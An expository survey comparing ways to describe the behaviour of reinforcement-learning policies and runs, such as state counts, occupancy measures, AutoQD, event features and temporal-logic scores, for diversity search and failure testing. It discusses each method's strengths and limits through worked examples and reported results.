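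Their method first searches over whole sequences of movements, represented as smooth curves with a few adjustable control points. At every time step, a sequence earns one reward for doing the task and another for being far from the nearest other sequence *at that same step*, so following another robot's route slightly later also counts as different. The method then uses the resulting paths as examples to train policies that can react to what happens. Over four tasks, including steering a rod through a maze and flipping a cube, the final policies were about 1.5 times as diverse as those of the best rival method and performed the tasks about as well.

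Braun and colleagues, however, measured that diversity without using order. They averaged certain features, such as an object's position or the contact forces on it, over all the states each policy visits, and measured how far each policy's averages were from those of the nearest other policy. If position were the only feature, two robots that circle a pillar in opposite directions would count as identical. The method's second stage rewards differences in the same averages, and when the researchers trained on the varied paths without such a reward, the variety collapsed. So the results support searching over whole paths, but they don't show that order is needed to tell the final policies apart.

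## The view that the states visited describe the behavior

The averages that Braun and colleagues used reflect another view, that a summary should record which states the agent visited and how often. A limping robot spends more time on one foot than on the other, and a drifting cart spends much of its time off center, whatever the exact sequence of steps. Such a summary doesn't require padding or aligning runs, and a short delay hardly changes it. Some supporters of this view also argue from theory that, under certain conditions, the states and actions an agent visits completely determine its policy.

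### Counting sensor readings in robot swarms

*Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (Gomes and Christensen, 2013) studies swarms, groups of robots that all run the same controller. Its descriptor uses only what the robots sense and do, because it was meant to work for any task.

The first measure is the combined state count. At every step, a program reads each robot's sensors and motors and rounds every value to low, medium or high. Each combination of rounded values is one state, and the program adds up how long the robots spend in each state, regardless of when or which robot. It then drops any state that takes up less than 1% of the time. This loses little, because in early trials the robots spent about 99% of the time in only 10% of the states they visited.

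The distance between two runs is the sum of the differences between their step counts in each state, divided by the sum of all the counts. If one run has 60 steps in state X and 40 in Y, and another has 40 in X and 60 in Z, the differences are 20, 40 and 60. The distance is 120/200, or 0.6.

The second measure, the sampled average state, divides a run into equal time windows and averages each sensor and motor value over all the robots and steps in each window. Gomes and Christensen tried 1, 10 and 50 windows in runs of 250 seconds. The measure ignores order with a single window, while with 50 it keeps the order of five-second blocks.

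They tested both measures in two tasks, with ten searches for each setting. The searches scored candidates 70% on novelty and 30% on fitness. In the first task, seven robots had to gather in one place. Fitness alone worked well on this task, and by the end the hand-designed descriptor significantly outperformed only the state count.

In the second task, three robots had to share a charging station that holds one robot at a time. Fitness-based search tended to get stuck on solutions where the robots never moved, to save energy, or where one robot found the station and never left. All the novelty searches did better. The hand-designed descriptor did best, and 50 windows gave significantly better results than one window or the state count.

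So some record of order helped in the second task but not in the first. Gomes and Christensen hypothesize that this is because robots can gather by repeating one simple pattern, whereas sharing a charger requires finding it and then taking turns. Two tasks are limited evidence, but Gomes and Christensen also describe an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which a single robot collected balls. Comparing its sensor and motor values step by step worked significantly better than comparing state counts, and also better than a hand-designed measure.

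State counts also don't capture how similar two states are. Two readings just above and just below the line between "medium" and "high" belong to different states, and the distance treats those states as completely unrelated. As the controllers became more complex, they visited more states but didn't have more of them in common. Two runs with no state in common are always at distance 1, even if they are nearly alike.

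### Fitting a distribution to the visited states

A smooth distribution avoids these sharp lines between states. In *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) compared several ways of fitting one. The simplest is a single Gaussian, a bell curve with one dimension for each number in the state. It records the average state, how widely the states spread and which numbers rise and fall together.

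A Gaussian has only one peak, though. If a cart spends half its time one unit left of center and half one unit right, its average position is 0 and its spread is 1. A cart that wanders around the middle with the same spread gets the same description, although it spends most of its time where the first cart hardly ever is.

Kanervisto and colleagues therefore proposed the policy supervector, which they adapted from a method for recognizing people by their voices. It works in three steps.

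1. A program pools the states visited by all the policies and fits a mixture of several Gaussians to them, often 64.
2. For each policy, it moves the center of each Gaussian toward the states that this policy visited nearby.
3. It joins the moved centers into one long list, the supervector. The distance between two policies depends on how far apart their corresponding centers are.

If a Gaussian has its center at μ, and a policy has *n* states near it with average *m*, the new center is

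$$\hat{\mu} = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)\mu, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n+16}$$

With 16 nearby states, the center moves halfway to the policy's own average, and with 144 it moves 90% of the way. Increasing the visits a hundredfold, to 14,400, only brings this to 99.9%. In this form, a supervector therefore shows where a policy goes within each region much better than how much time it spends there. Kanervisto and colleagues mention also adapting each Gaussian's weight, which would record the time spent, but they did not do so.

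They tested the descriptions on 100 saved versions of each of several agents, in five standard control tasks. Supervectors needed fewer runs than single Gaussians to give stable distances. Plain counting also worked well in small tasks, but it ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine when each of the 24 numbers that describe a two-legged walker was divided into ten intervals.

Kanervisto and colleagues tested novelty search on a point that earns a reward for moving upward but has to go around a wall first. Over ten repetitions, both the single Gaussian and the supervector helped the search get past the wall. Using only the final state did slightly better, though not significantly. They think this is because moving away from earlier end points also tends to bring the point closer to its goal. As in Lehman and Stanley's maze, recording where else the agent has been seems to add little when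 the goal is to reach a place.

### How AutoQD compares policies

Kanervisto and colleagues left out actions on purpose. Two policies can agree everywhere except at a doorway, where one goes through and the other turns back. Their actions are then nearly identical, but they spend their time in different rooms. *AutoQD*, by Saeed Hedayatian and Stefanos Nikolaidis, deals with this by recording actions together with the states in which the agent takes them.

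The method starts from the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Here *P* is the probability that the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *t*. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so each step gets a little less weight than the one before. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1.

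When states are continuous, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same one, so it is no use counting visits. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis instead use random Fourier features, which are waves with random directions, wavelengths and starting points. Each wave gives every combination of state and action a height:

$$\phi_i(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}\,\cos\left(w_i \cdot (s,a) + b_i\right)$$

The program picks *w* and *b* at random once and keeps them fixed. It uses *D* = 100 waves. For each wave, it averages the height over the steps of a run, using the discounted weights, and then averages the results over five runs. This gives a list of 100 numbers for each policy.

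The two carts above show why waves help. One is always a unit to the left or right of the middle, and suppose the other stays exactly in the middle. Both have an average position of 0. But the wave cos(π*x*) is −1 at both *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, and 1 at *x* = 0, so its average is −1 for the first cart and 1 for the second. A hundred random waves miss far fewer differences than a single wave does.

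The straight-line distance between two such lists approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \left\| \mathbb{E}_{P}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\phi] \right\|$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average. With the infinite set of features that the waves approximate, this distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the chance of a given error falls exponentially as the numbers of waves and runs increase.

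A grid for 100 numbers would be far too large, so the last step reduces them to four. The program finds the directions in which the policies found so far differ most, giving more weight to policies that earn more reward, and scales each direction so that most policies fall between −1 and 1. It repeats this five times during the search as the archive fills. With ten intervals for each of the four numbers, the grid has 10,000 cells.

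The proof covers the distances between the lists of 100 numbers, but not the four-number descriptors that determine each policy's cell. Two policies with very different occupancy measures can be assigned to the same cell if they differ in a direction that the projection dropped. A tester would also have to change the weighting, which counts differences among successful policies more heavily than differences among failing ones.

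### The comparison in six tasks

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested the method on six simulated robots, with three random seeds each. They compared it with five other methods: a search with hand-designed descriptors, two versions of AURORA (which learns descriptors from recorded states), and two methods that train only ten policies at a time.

The evaluation used three scores. The first places each method's policies in a grid using hand-designed descriptors and adds up their rewards. The second, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct policies a collection contains. Ten identical policies score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. The third multiplies the Vendi score by the average reward, after rescaling. Each cell below gives AutoQD's result first and the best competing method's second.

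| Robot | Score in the hand-designed grid (× 10⁴) | Vendi score | Vendi score × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 / 182.6 | 72.4 / 39.5 | 60.2 / 39.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 / 24.9 | 5.3 / 5.8 | 1.4 / 2.4 |
| Hopper | 1.8 / 1.4 | 4.5 / 3.3 | 1.9 / 1.8 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 / 11.1 | 16.9 / 7.2 | 6.0 / 3.8 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 / 13.0 | 8.4 / 10.2 | 7.2 / 9.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 / 3.4 | 12.2 / 5.5 | 5.2 / 2.1 |

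AutoQD led on every score for four of the robots. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, AURORA did better on both Vendi scores. AutoQD had found many varied but slow ways of sliding along the ground with small leg movements. For Walker2d, which has two legs, the hand-designed descriptors did better on both Vendi scores. AutoQD concentrated on foot movements and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. In both cases, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect that the search settled early on stable movements and that four numbers were too few to represent many others.

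With only three seeds, some of these gaps are uncertain. AutoQD's Vendi score for Walker2d has a standard error of 3.2, which is larger than the gap between that score and the best one.

The Vendi scores also favor AutoQD by design, because they measure how similar two policies are using the same kind of random waves that AutoQD uses. The evaluation used a separate, larger set of waves, so AutoQD could not benefit from the quirks of particular waves, but it still applied AutoQD's measure of difference to every method.

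The score in the hand-designed grid is better evidence because AutoQD did not use the grid's descriptors. AutoQD came first on that score for all six robots, ahead of even the search that used those descriptors directly. That search seems to have failed altogether on BipedalWalker, where its best policy earned a reward of about 7 and AutoQD's best earned 239. However, the score combines variety with reward. By number of filled cells alone, one version of AURORA beat AutoQD on Walker2d, 216 to 157.

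None of this tests whether ignoring order does harm. For every robot except Swimmer, the hand-designed descriptors were the share of time each foot touched the ground, which also stays the same when the steps of a run are reordered. A method that found the same foot contacts in many different orders would not have scored higher for it.

### What the visits determine

*AutoQD* calls the occupancy measure a "complete characterization of policy behavior". The claim rests on an older result, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use to train agents that copy an expert. One can recover the policy from its occupancy measure by division:

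$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}$$

If a state has 2% of the total weight, and pushing left in that state has 1.5%, the agent pushes left there 75% of the time. No other policy of the same type has the same occupancy measure.

This only works for states that the policy visits, because for any other state the formula divides zero by zero. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that in games with several players, a copy can match an expert's occupancy measure exactly and still be easy to beat, because an opponent can steer the game into states that the expert never visited. A tester has the same problem when a new scenario takes the agent into states that the recorded runs never reached.

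Actions also need to be recorded. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game with three states in which two sets of policies spend a third of their time in each state. On average, one set earns two-thirds of a point per step and the other loses one point per step, because they take different actions in the same states. A Gaussian or a supervector fitted to the states alone would be the same for both. Recording each state with the next one doesn't fully solve this, because several policies can share the same distribution of such pairs, according to *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018).

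The result also assumes that the policy is memoryless, so its choice depends only on the current state. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that, under mild conditions, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. Their example has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". Suppose there is no discount, and one agent counts its steps, continues nine times and then stops. A memoryless agent that stops with probability 0.1 at each step has the same expected number of visits and of each action. But the first agent's runs all last ten steps, while 10% of the second agent's end after one step and about 12% last more than 20.

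Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, give an example with more obvious consequences. An agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. With memory, it can explore one and then the other in every run, but without memory it can do no better than choose a room at random each time it is in the middle. If it is equally likely to choose either room, half of its runs cover one room twice and miss the other. Averaged over many runs, both agents divide their time equally between the rooms, so the average does not show that half of the memoryless agent's runs missed a room.

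Agents often have memory in practice. The swarm robots that Gomes and Christensen tested had recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Their sensors also had a short range, whereas the theorem assumes that the agent sees everything that affects what happens next. The theorem therefore can't be the reason state counts were still useful in their searches.

The theorem is of little use in a search for failures. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) states the one-to-one relation for "a single environment", where different visits must come from different policies. A tester keeps the policy fixed, so the theorem could at best help identify the policy, which is the same in every test.

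The share of time spent in each state doesn't identify the scenario either. If a robot drives exactly one lap of a ring road, the share of time it spends at each point is the same wherever it starts. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis value stable descriptors, and in 32 runs per policy theirs often varied far less than those of rival methods. That stability doesn't help a tester, who needs to tell apart runs of the same policy.

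Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, compare runs of one policy. They search for starting states that lead a trained agent to behave in varied ways, so that people can see what it has learned. One of their measures is the share of possible positions that a run visits. Another is the average distance from each state in one run to the nearest state in the other, calculated in both directions. Neither measure relies on a theorem about policies, and both work on single runs. But if two runs pass through the same states, the second measure gives a distance of 0, even if one agent hurried past a dangerous spot and the other stayed there for most of the run.

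### What happens to order and to late events

That the order of steps drops out of these summaries follows from simple arithmetic. As Mutti and colleagues define it, the visit frequency of a state *s* in a run of *T* steps is

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}(s_t = s)$$

where the term after the sum sign is 1 if the agent is in *s* at step *t* and 0 if not. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the steps leaves every frequency unchanged. The same goes for anything that depends only on these frequencies, such as a state count, a fitted Gaussian or the average height of a wave. More waves or finer intervals can't bring the order back.

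A reasonable reply is that a well-chosen state already contains some information about the order of the steps. If the state includes velocity, for example, the two robots that circle a pillar in opposite directions have different visit frequencies. Someone with the exact states and a simulator could often put the steps back in order, because each state and action leads to the next state.

Nobody can recover the order of the states from rounded counts or four numbers, and velocity shows only what is happening at the moment. Suppose one cart stays left of center for 250 steps and then right of center for 250, while another does the reverse. Apart from the start, only the few steps in which each cart crosses the middle show which side came first, and those steps have little effect on an average over 500.

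The discount in the occupancy measure makes order matter, but it does so by giving later steps less weight. The table shows this effect in a run of 500 steps.

| Discount γ | Weight of step 500 relative to step 1 | Share of the run's weight in the first 50 steps | Share in the last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 61% | 12% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 40% | 0.4% |

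With a discount of 0.99, a common choice in training, the last 50 steps of a 500-step run together weigh less than half as much as the first step alone. If a cart behaves normally for 450 steps and then lunges off the track, its summary will be almost the same as that of a cart that stays on. A wobble at the start changes the summary a great deal, even if it has no consequences. Testers need the opposite weighting, since failures often come at the end of a run.

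*AutoQD* used a discount of 0.999, which avoids most of this problem but weakens another part of the argument. The proof first treats runs as endless, but real runs stop. According to the paper's appendix, cutting a run off after *T* steps can shift the list of averages by at most √2 × γᵀ, where the list's length is at most √2. After 500 steps, the largest possible shift is 0.7% of the maximum length with a discount of 0.99, but 61% with 0.999. These percentages match the table's first column of results because a discount that makes the missing steps negligible also makes the late steps negligible.

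The cutoff may even be useful for describing failures, because AutoQD does not rescale the weights when a run ends early. With a discount of 0.999, the weights add up to about 0.06 for a run of 60 steps and 0.39 for one of 500, so the averages for short runs are generally closer to zero. The list therefore contains some information about how long the agent lasted, although the projection to four numbers may lose it.

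A more direct way to preserve when the agent visited each state is to record a separate distribution for every step, as *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) does in its analysis of runs of fixed length. All steps can then count equally. But a run of 500 steps needs 500 distributions, and a single run provides only one state for each. The time windows that Gomes and Christensen used are a compromise. With ten windows of 50 steps, the cart that goes left first and the one that goes right first have clearly different summaries, while a delay of one step changes each window's average only slightly.

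## The view that a few named features and events should be chosen

On this view, someone who knows the task should pick a few features and events to record, such as the largest tilt or the time the agent takes to recover, and leave out everything else. Splitting a run into ten time windows shows roughly when a cart was off center, but a tester who wants to know how long it stayed outside its safe range could record that time directly.

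Named features are easier for people to interpret. If an archive cell holds runs in which the cart left its range twice and never for more than 40 steps, an engineer knows roughly what happened before watching any of them. A cell that stands for a mixture of 100 random waves is much harder to interpret. Using only two or three features also keeps the grid small enough to fill. Choosing the features lets the tester decide which differences matter. For example, someone testing delivery drones can record the smallest distance to a building and ignore which way the drone was facing.

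The obvious drawback is that the search can't reward differences that the tester didn't think to measure.

### Averages over a run

The simplest features are averages. For a walking robot, let θₜ be the angle of its body from vertical at step *t*, and let *f*ₜ be 1 when its left foot touches the ground and 0 when it doesn't. Over a run of *T* steps, the average lean and the share of time the foot is down are

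$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\theta_t|, \qquad \bar f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t$$

The absolute value keeps forward and backward leans from canceling out.

If the left foot is down for 180 of 300 time steps and the right foot for 120, their shares of the time are 0.6 and 0.4, which suggests a limp. But a robot that walks with alternate feet and one that hops with both feet together can both have shares of 0.5 and 0.5. A third feature, the share of time both feet are down, distinguishes them because it is 0 for the first robot and 0.5 for the second. When named features give the same values to two runs that someone wants to distinguish, it is often this easy to see which feature to add.

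Averages of this kind ignore the order of the steps, just as visit frequencies do.

### Counting events

A count can separate runs that have the same average. Suppose a cart should stay within *c* units of the center. The number of times it leaves that range is

$$N = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left(|x_{t-1}| \le c \ \text{ and } \ |x_t| > c\right)$$

where each term is 1 if the cart crosses the limit at that step and 0 otherwise. One cart might leave once and stay out for 100 steps, while another leaves 20 times for five steps each. Both spend 100 steps out of range, but their counts are 1 and 20. The count is sensitive to small wobbles, though. A cart that trembles right at the limit can add dozens of crossings, so it may be better to count a new exit only after the cart has come well back inside.

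Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, applied counts to agents built on large language models. Their main tests used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands such as "go to" or "open" and has 50 steps to finish a chore. One descriptor sorts the commands into 15 types, including going somewhere, taking, heating and examining, and gives each type's share of the run:

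$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left(\mathrm{type}(a_t) = k\right)$$

The other descriptor looks only at the "go to" commands and gives the share that went to each location.

Fu and colleagues used these descriptors to train a single model to solve tasks in varied ways. The model attempts each task eight times, and the program measures the average distance from each attempt's descriptor to the other seven. It rescales these distances within the group and adds them, with a weight of 0.3, to the usual training signal for success. Each attempt needs its own bonus because the training method compares the eight attempts with each other, and an equal bonus for all of them would cancel out.

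They then ran each trained model eight times on each of 128 tasks. The table gives the average distance between successful runs of the same task.

| Training | Successful runs | Distance between action shares | Distance between location shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 91.6% | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Bonus for varied actions | 86.8% | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| Bonus for varied locations | 90.5% | 0.060 | 0.132 |

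Each bonus had its largest effect on the descriptor it used. Penalizing the untreated model for repeating words hardly changed either distance. The drop in success is less certain, since each row comes from one training run. With a different measure of variety, the action bonus did not lower success, and the location bonus lowered it to 87.8%.

The variety also helped when one way of solving a task was ruled out. Fu and colleagues selected 15 tasks that an agent could solve by fetching an object from either of two kinds of places, then made one kind off limits. When they told the agent to avoid those places, a model trained with a stronger location bonus succeeded in 85.4% of runs, compared with 77.1% for the model without a bonus. When they blocked the places without warning, the figures were 85.4% and 77.9%. On the unchanged tasks, the model with the bonus did slightly worse, at 97.5% compared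 with 99.2%.

They measured variety only among successful runs, so the results don't show whether the counts can tell failures apart, and there are good reasons to doubt that they can. An agent that examines an object before putting it away has the same action shares as one that examines it afterwards. The action shares also leave out which objects the agent handled, so putting the wrong object in the cabinet looks the same as putting the right one there. And because the counts are divided by the length of the run, an agent that repeats the same few actions for 50 steps can have the same descriptor as one that does them once and stops.

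A single mistake also changes the descriptor less in a longer run. Replacing one action with one of another type moves the descriptor by 0.14 in a ten-step run but by only 0.03 in a 50-step run. A mistake that ruins a 50-step task can therefore move the descriptor by less than the average distance between successful runs of the model without a bonus.

Counting pairs of consecutive actions restores some of the order. Fu and colleagues did this in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where four directions of movement give 16 possible pairs. The 15 household action types would give 225 pairs, many of them rare. These counts would distinguish the agent that examines first from the one that examines last, but not an early mistake from the same mistake made 40 steps later.

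### Recording when things happen

Other features measure time directly. Suppose a cart's safe range is one unit on either side of the center. In a 500-step run, the cart is outside that range from step 121 to step 150 and again from step 301 to step 420.

| Feature | How to compute it | Value for this run |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing | the first *t* with \|*x*ₜ\| > 1 | 121 |
| Time to recover | steps from the first crossing until \|*x*ₜ\| ≤ 1 again | 30 |
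| Longest violation | the longest unbroken series of steps with \|*x*ₜ\| > 1 | 120 |

The time to recover measures only the first excursion, which is the shorter one here. A tester who is mainly worried about long excursions should use the longest violation instead.

The values are harder to define when the event never happens. If a cart never leaves its range and the program enters 500 as its first crossing, that cart looks the same as one that leaves at the last step. A separate yes-or-no entry for whether the event happened avoids this. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) uses a descriptor from earlier work for robots chasing prey. The descriptor records both whether the robots caught the prey and how long the run lasted.

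Gradual changes may never cross a limit, so they need features of another kind. The trend is the slope of the straight line that best fits the run:

$$b = \frac{\sum_{t}(t-\bar t)(x_t-\bar x)}{\sum_{t}(t-\bar t)^2}$$

A simpler alternative is the average over the last *w* steps minus the average over the first *w*:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=T-w+1}^{T} x_t \;-\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=1}^{w} x_t$$

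If a cart moves steadily from the center to 0.8 units over 500 steps, its slope is 0.0016 units per step. With *w* = 50, the difference is 0.72. The cart has no first crossing, time to recover or violation, because it never leaves its range. If the cart swings out in the middle of the run and comes back, the difference is unaffected because it leaves out the middle steps. The slope uses every step, but it can still be zero because a swing before the midpoint can cancel one after it.

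Each of these features takes one or two numbers to record. They also let a tester keep the timing of one event without the rest of the path, much as Mazouni and colleagues did when they described a Lunar Lander run by its first contact with the ground.

### Turning a sentence about a run into a score

Features based on a limit can differ sharply between nearly identical runs. If the limit is 1 unit, a cart that swings out to 1.01 units has a violation, but one that swings out to 0.99 does not. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time, allows each statement to have a graded score instead of a yes or no.

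*An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules for scoring a statement. The score of a simple statement, such as "the cart is within one unit of the center", is the margin by which it holds, here 1 − |*x*ₜ|, so a negative score means the cart is outside that range. "Always" takes the lowest score over the given period, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "not" reverses the sign.

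Take the statement "eventually the cart is back in range and stays there". The tester has to say how long it must stay, *β* steps, and by which step *α* that stretch must begin. The score is then

$$\rho = \max_{1 \le t \le \alpha}\ \ \min_{t \le u < t+\beta} \left(1 - |x_u|\right)$$

The table works this out for a run of eight steps with *β* = 3 and *α* = 6.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
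|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from center | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Margin | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Lowest margin over this step and the next two | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |

The highest value in the last row is 0.3, so the statement is true with 0.3 units to spare. If the recovery had to begin by step 4, the score would be −0.2, and the statement would be false.

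Without *α* and *β*, the score would not depend on when the cart recovered. If the cart only had to return to range at some point and stay there until the end of the run, the score would always equal the margin at the last step, here 0.7. No stretch that lasts to the end can have a lowest margin above the final one, and the stretch containing only the last step matches it. The score would therefore be a final-state descriptor.

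Even with them, the score measures distance, not time, so a cart that is back in range by step 2 and one that takes until step 6 can both score 0.3. The statement also doesn't require the cart to leave the range, so a cart that starts in range and stays there for three steps satisfies it whatever happens next.

Chen and colleagues deal with both problems by measuring the first recovery in units of time. Their motivating example is a self-driving car that sometimes has to leave its lane because another vehicle crowds it. "Always stay in the lane" is the wrong test for such a car, which should return quickly and then keep to its lane for a good while. Starting from a violation, they record how long the system takes to recover and how long it then stays in range, and compare both with the limits:

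$$(\alpha - t_{\mathrm{rec}},\ \ t_{\mathrm{dur}} - \beta)$$

In this version, *α* is the longest acceptable recovery time. In the eight-step run, the cart leaves the range at step 2, returns three steps later and stays in range for the remaining four steps. If it may take five steps to recover and must then stay in range for three, the pair is (2, 1). Both numbers are positive, so the cart met both requirements, with two steps to spare on recovery and one on staying in range. The two numbers are kept separate because a fast recovery that doesn't last is not obviously better or worse than a slow one that does.

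They applied this to a simulated drone that delivers packages to two rooftops. The drone should stay at least 1.5 meters from the buildings, but its load makes it spiral as it climbs, and it repeatedly gets too close. With both time limits set to four seconds, one of its two worst pairs was (−0.25, 5.8), meaning it took 4.25 seconds to get clear and then kept its distance for 9.8 seconds. The other was (4, −4). The drone got the same pair for its height limit, which it never broke, because the calculation also starts from the last moment of the flight, when there is no time left to stay in range. Anyone who uses the worst case as a descriptor should leave out the last few seconds, or every run will seem to have failed at the end.

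Graded scores have a weakness as a guide for a search. "Always" and "eventually" each pick out one value, so a run can change at all the other steps without affecting the score. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) describes cases in which a standard optimization method stopped almost immediately because all the neighboring inputs had the same score. It recommends also exploring a system's behaviors independently of the score. Used as descriptors, such scores would not distinguish the runs those inputs produce.

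One can also leave the numbers in a statement blank and find the values that make it just true for each run. *Time Series Learning using Monotonic Logical Properties* (2018) uses the example "between time τ and 20, the car's speed is always less than *h*". Suppose a car drives at 30 and drops to 10 at time 12. If τ is 0, *h* has to be just above 30, but if τ is 12, it can be just above 10. The possible pairs show when the car slowed down and by how much. A fixed rule for choosing one pair then gives each run a two-number descriptor. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues used this method in *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time Series Data* to sort recordings of a diesel engine by whether it overshot its target a lot, a little or not at all. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed using such statements to sort violations of a specification, since different violations can come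 from different defects.

### Sorting near collisions between aircraft

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, used temporal logic to group the failures of a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. Their data were 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft, of which 863 ended in a near collision, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each encounter was recorded for 50 seconds, with 77 measurements per second.

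Their method builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts the records into groups. Each question is a temporal-logic statement, such as "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". To choose a question, an evolutionary search tries many statements and prefers those that separate near collisions cleanly from safe encounters, with a penalty for long ones. The answers that lead to a group also serve as its description. One tree produced 16 groups, six of which were kinds of near collision. Lee and colleagues describe three of them in detail:

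- The aircraft keep their distance until one of them suddenly climbs or descends toward the other. In one example, this happens five seconds before the near collision. Pilots take about five seconds to respond, so hardly any warning system could have helped.
- The aircraft cross in altitude early on and seem to be separating, so the system holds back its warning. Then they turn back toward each other.
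- The aircraft cross in altitude after the first warning but before the pilot has reacted, so the advised maneuvers bring them closer together.

These runs all end with two aircraft too close together, so they would be hard to tell apart with a final-state descriptor. An engineer would want to distinguish them because the first group is probably beyond the system's control, while the last one involves the system's own advice.

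Statements that something happens "at some point" also tolerate shifts in time. In a separate test on recordings of eight words in Australian sign language, the method identified 98.7% correctly, compared with 75.9% for an ordinary decision tree, which tests the value of a measurement at a fixed moment. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to people signing at different speeds. On the aircraft data, the method was right in 95.9% of cases and the ordinary tree in 93.8%, while guessing "safe" every time would have been right in 91.4%.

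The method is limited as a way to find distinct failures because the tree learns to separate near collisions from safe encounters, not one kind of near collision from another. If two faults differ from safe flight in the same way, a single question can put both in the same group, and splitting them would not help the tree separate near collisions from safe encounters. The six groups also come from one of 20 trees, and another tree might have produced different groups.

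### Deciding which features to include

Experiments with robot swarms suggest that adding features can do harm even when the grid can hold them. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, used the same charging and gathering tasks as Gomes and Christensen. They gave the charging task to five robots and compared two descriptors that each summarize the whole run. The short one has two numbers, the share of robots that survive and the average energy of the living robots. The long one adds the living robots' average speed and their average distance from the station.

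Each search was run 30 times. With the short descriptor, novelty search consistently found controllers that kept four or five robots alive. With the long one, its best controllers were significantly worse, because the search could produce new combinations of speed and distance without keeping any robots alive, which is much easier than teaching them to take turns. In almost all the regions it explored, no more than one robot survived.

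A longer descriptor did not always harm the search. In the gathering task, one descriptor recorded the robots' average distance from the center of the group every five seconds, and another recorded the number of clusters at the same interval. Combining them doubled the length from 50 numbers to 100, and the search did at least as well as before. A swarm in many clusters is necessarily spread out, so the two features mostly change together, and combining them added few new behaviors unrelated to gathering.

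Gomes and colleagues found that rewarding fitness along with novelty fixed the search with four features. One version scored each candidate 75% on novelty and 25% on fitness. The other rewarded novelty only in candidates whose fitness exceeded a slowly rising threshold. Both did significantly better than novelty alone with the long descriptor and about as well as it with the short one. This is somewhat reassuring for testers who use MAP-Elites, because each cell already keeps the scenario in which the agent does worst. But irrelevant features would still multiply the cells, and the search would use much of its budget filling the extra ones.

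The short descriptor also had a drawback. In one of the cleverer solutions, a robot charges, moves a short distance away and waits there almost motionless to save energy. The search found this strategy less often with the short descriptor, which does not record speed. The features that drew the search away from solving the task also helped it find different solutions, which are what a tester wants.

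A year later, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen tried to make the choice depend less on the experimenter's intuition. They had looked through earlier descriptors, such as the number of passes in a simulated soccer game or which of seven light switches a robot had activated, and noticed that most were built from a few simple ingredients. Their method assembles these ingredients automatically:

1. The experimenter lists the groups of things in the task, such as robots, walls or a charging station, along with the properties of each that can change.
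2. At every step, a program records the size of each group, the average of each property, how spread out each group is and how far apart the groups are.
3. At the end of the run, it takes the average and the final value of each of these features and adds the length of the run.
4. It puts all the numbers on a common scale and can also weight them by how closely they are related to fitness.

The weight of a feature *k* is 0.25 + *I*(*F*; *k*), where *I* is the mutual information between the feature and the fitness score *F*, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The constant keeps every feature's weight above zero.

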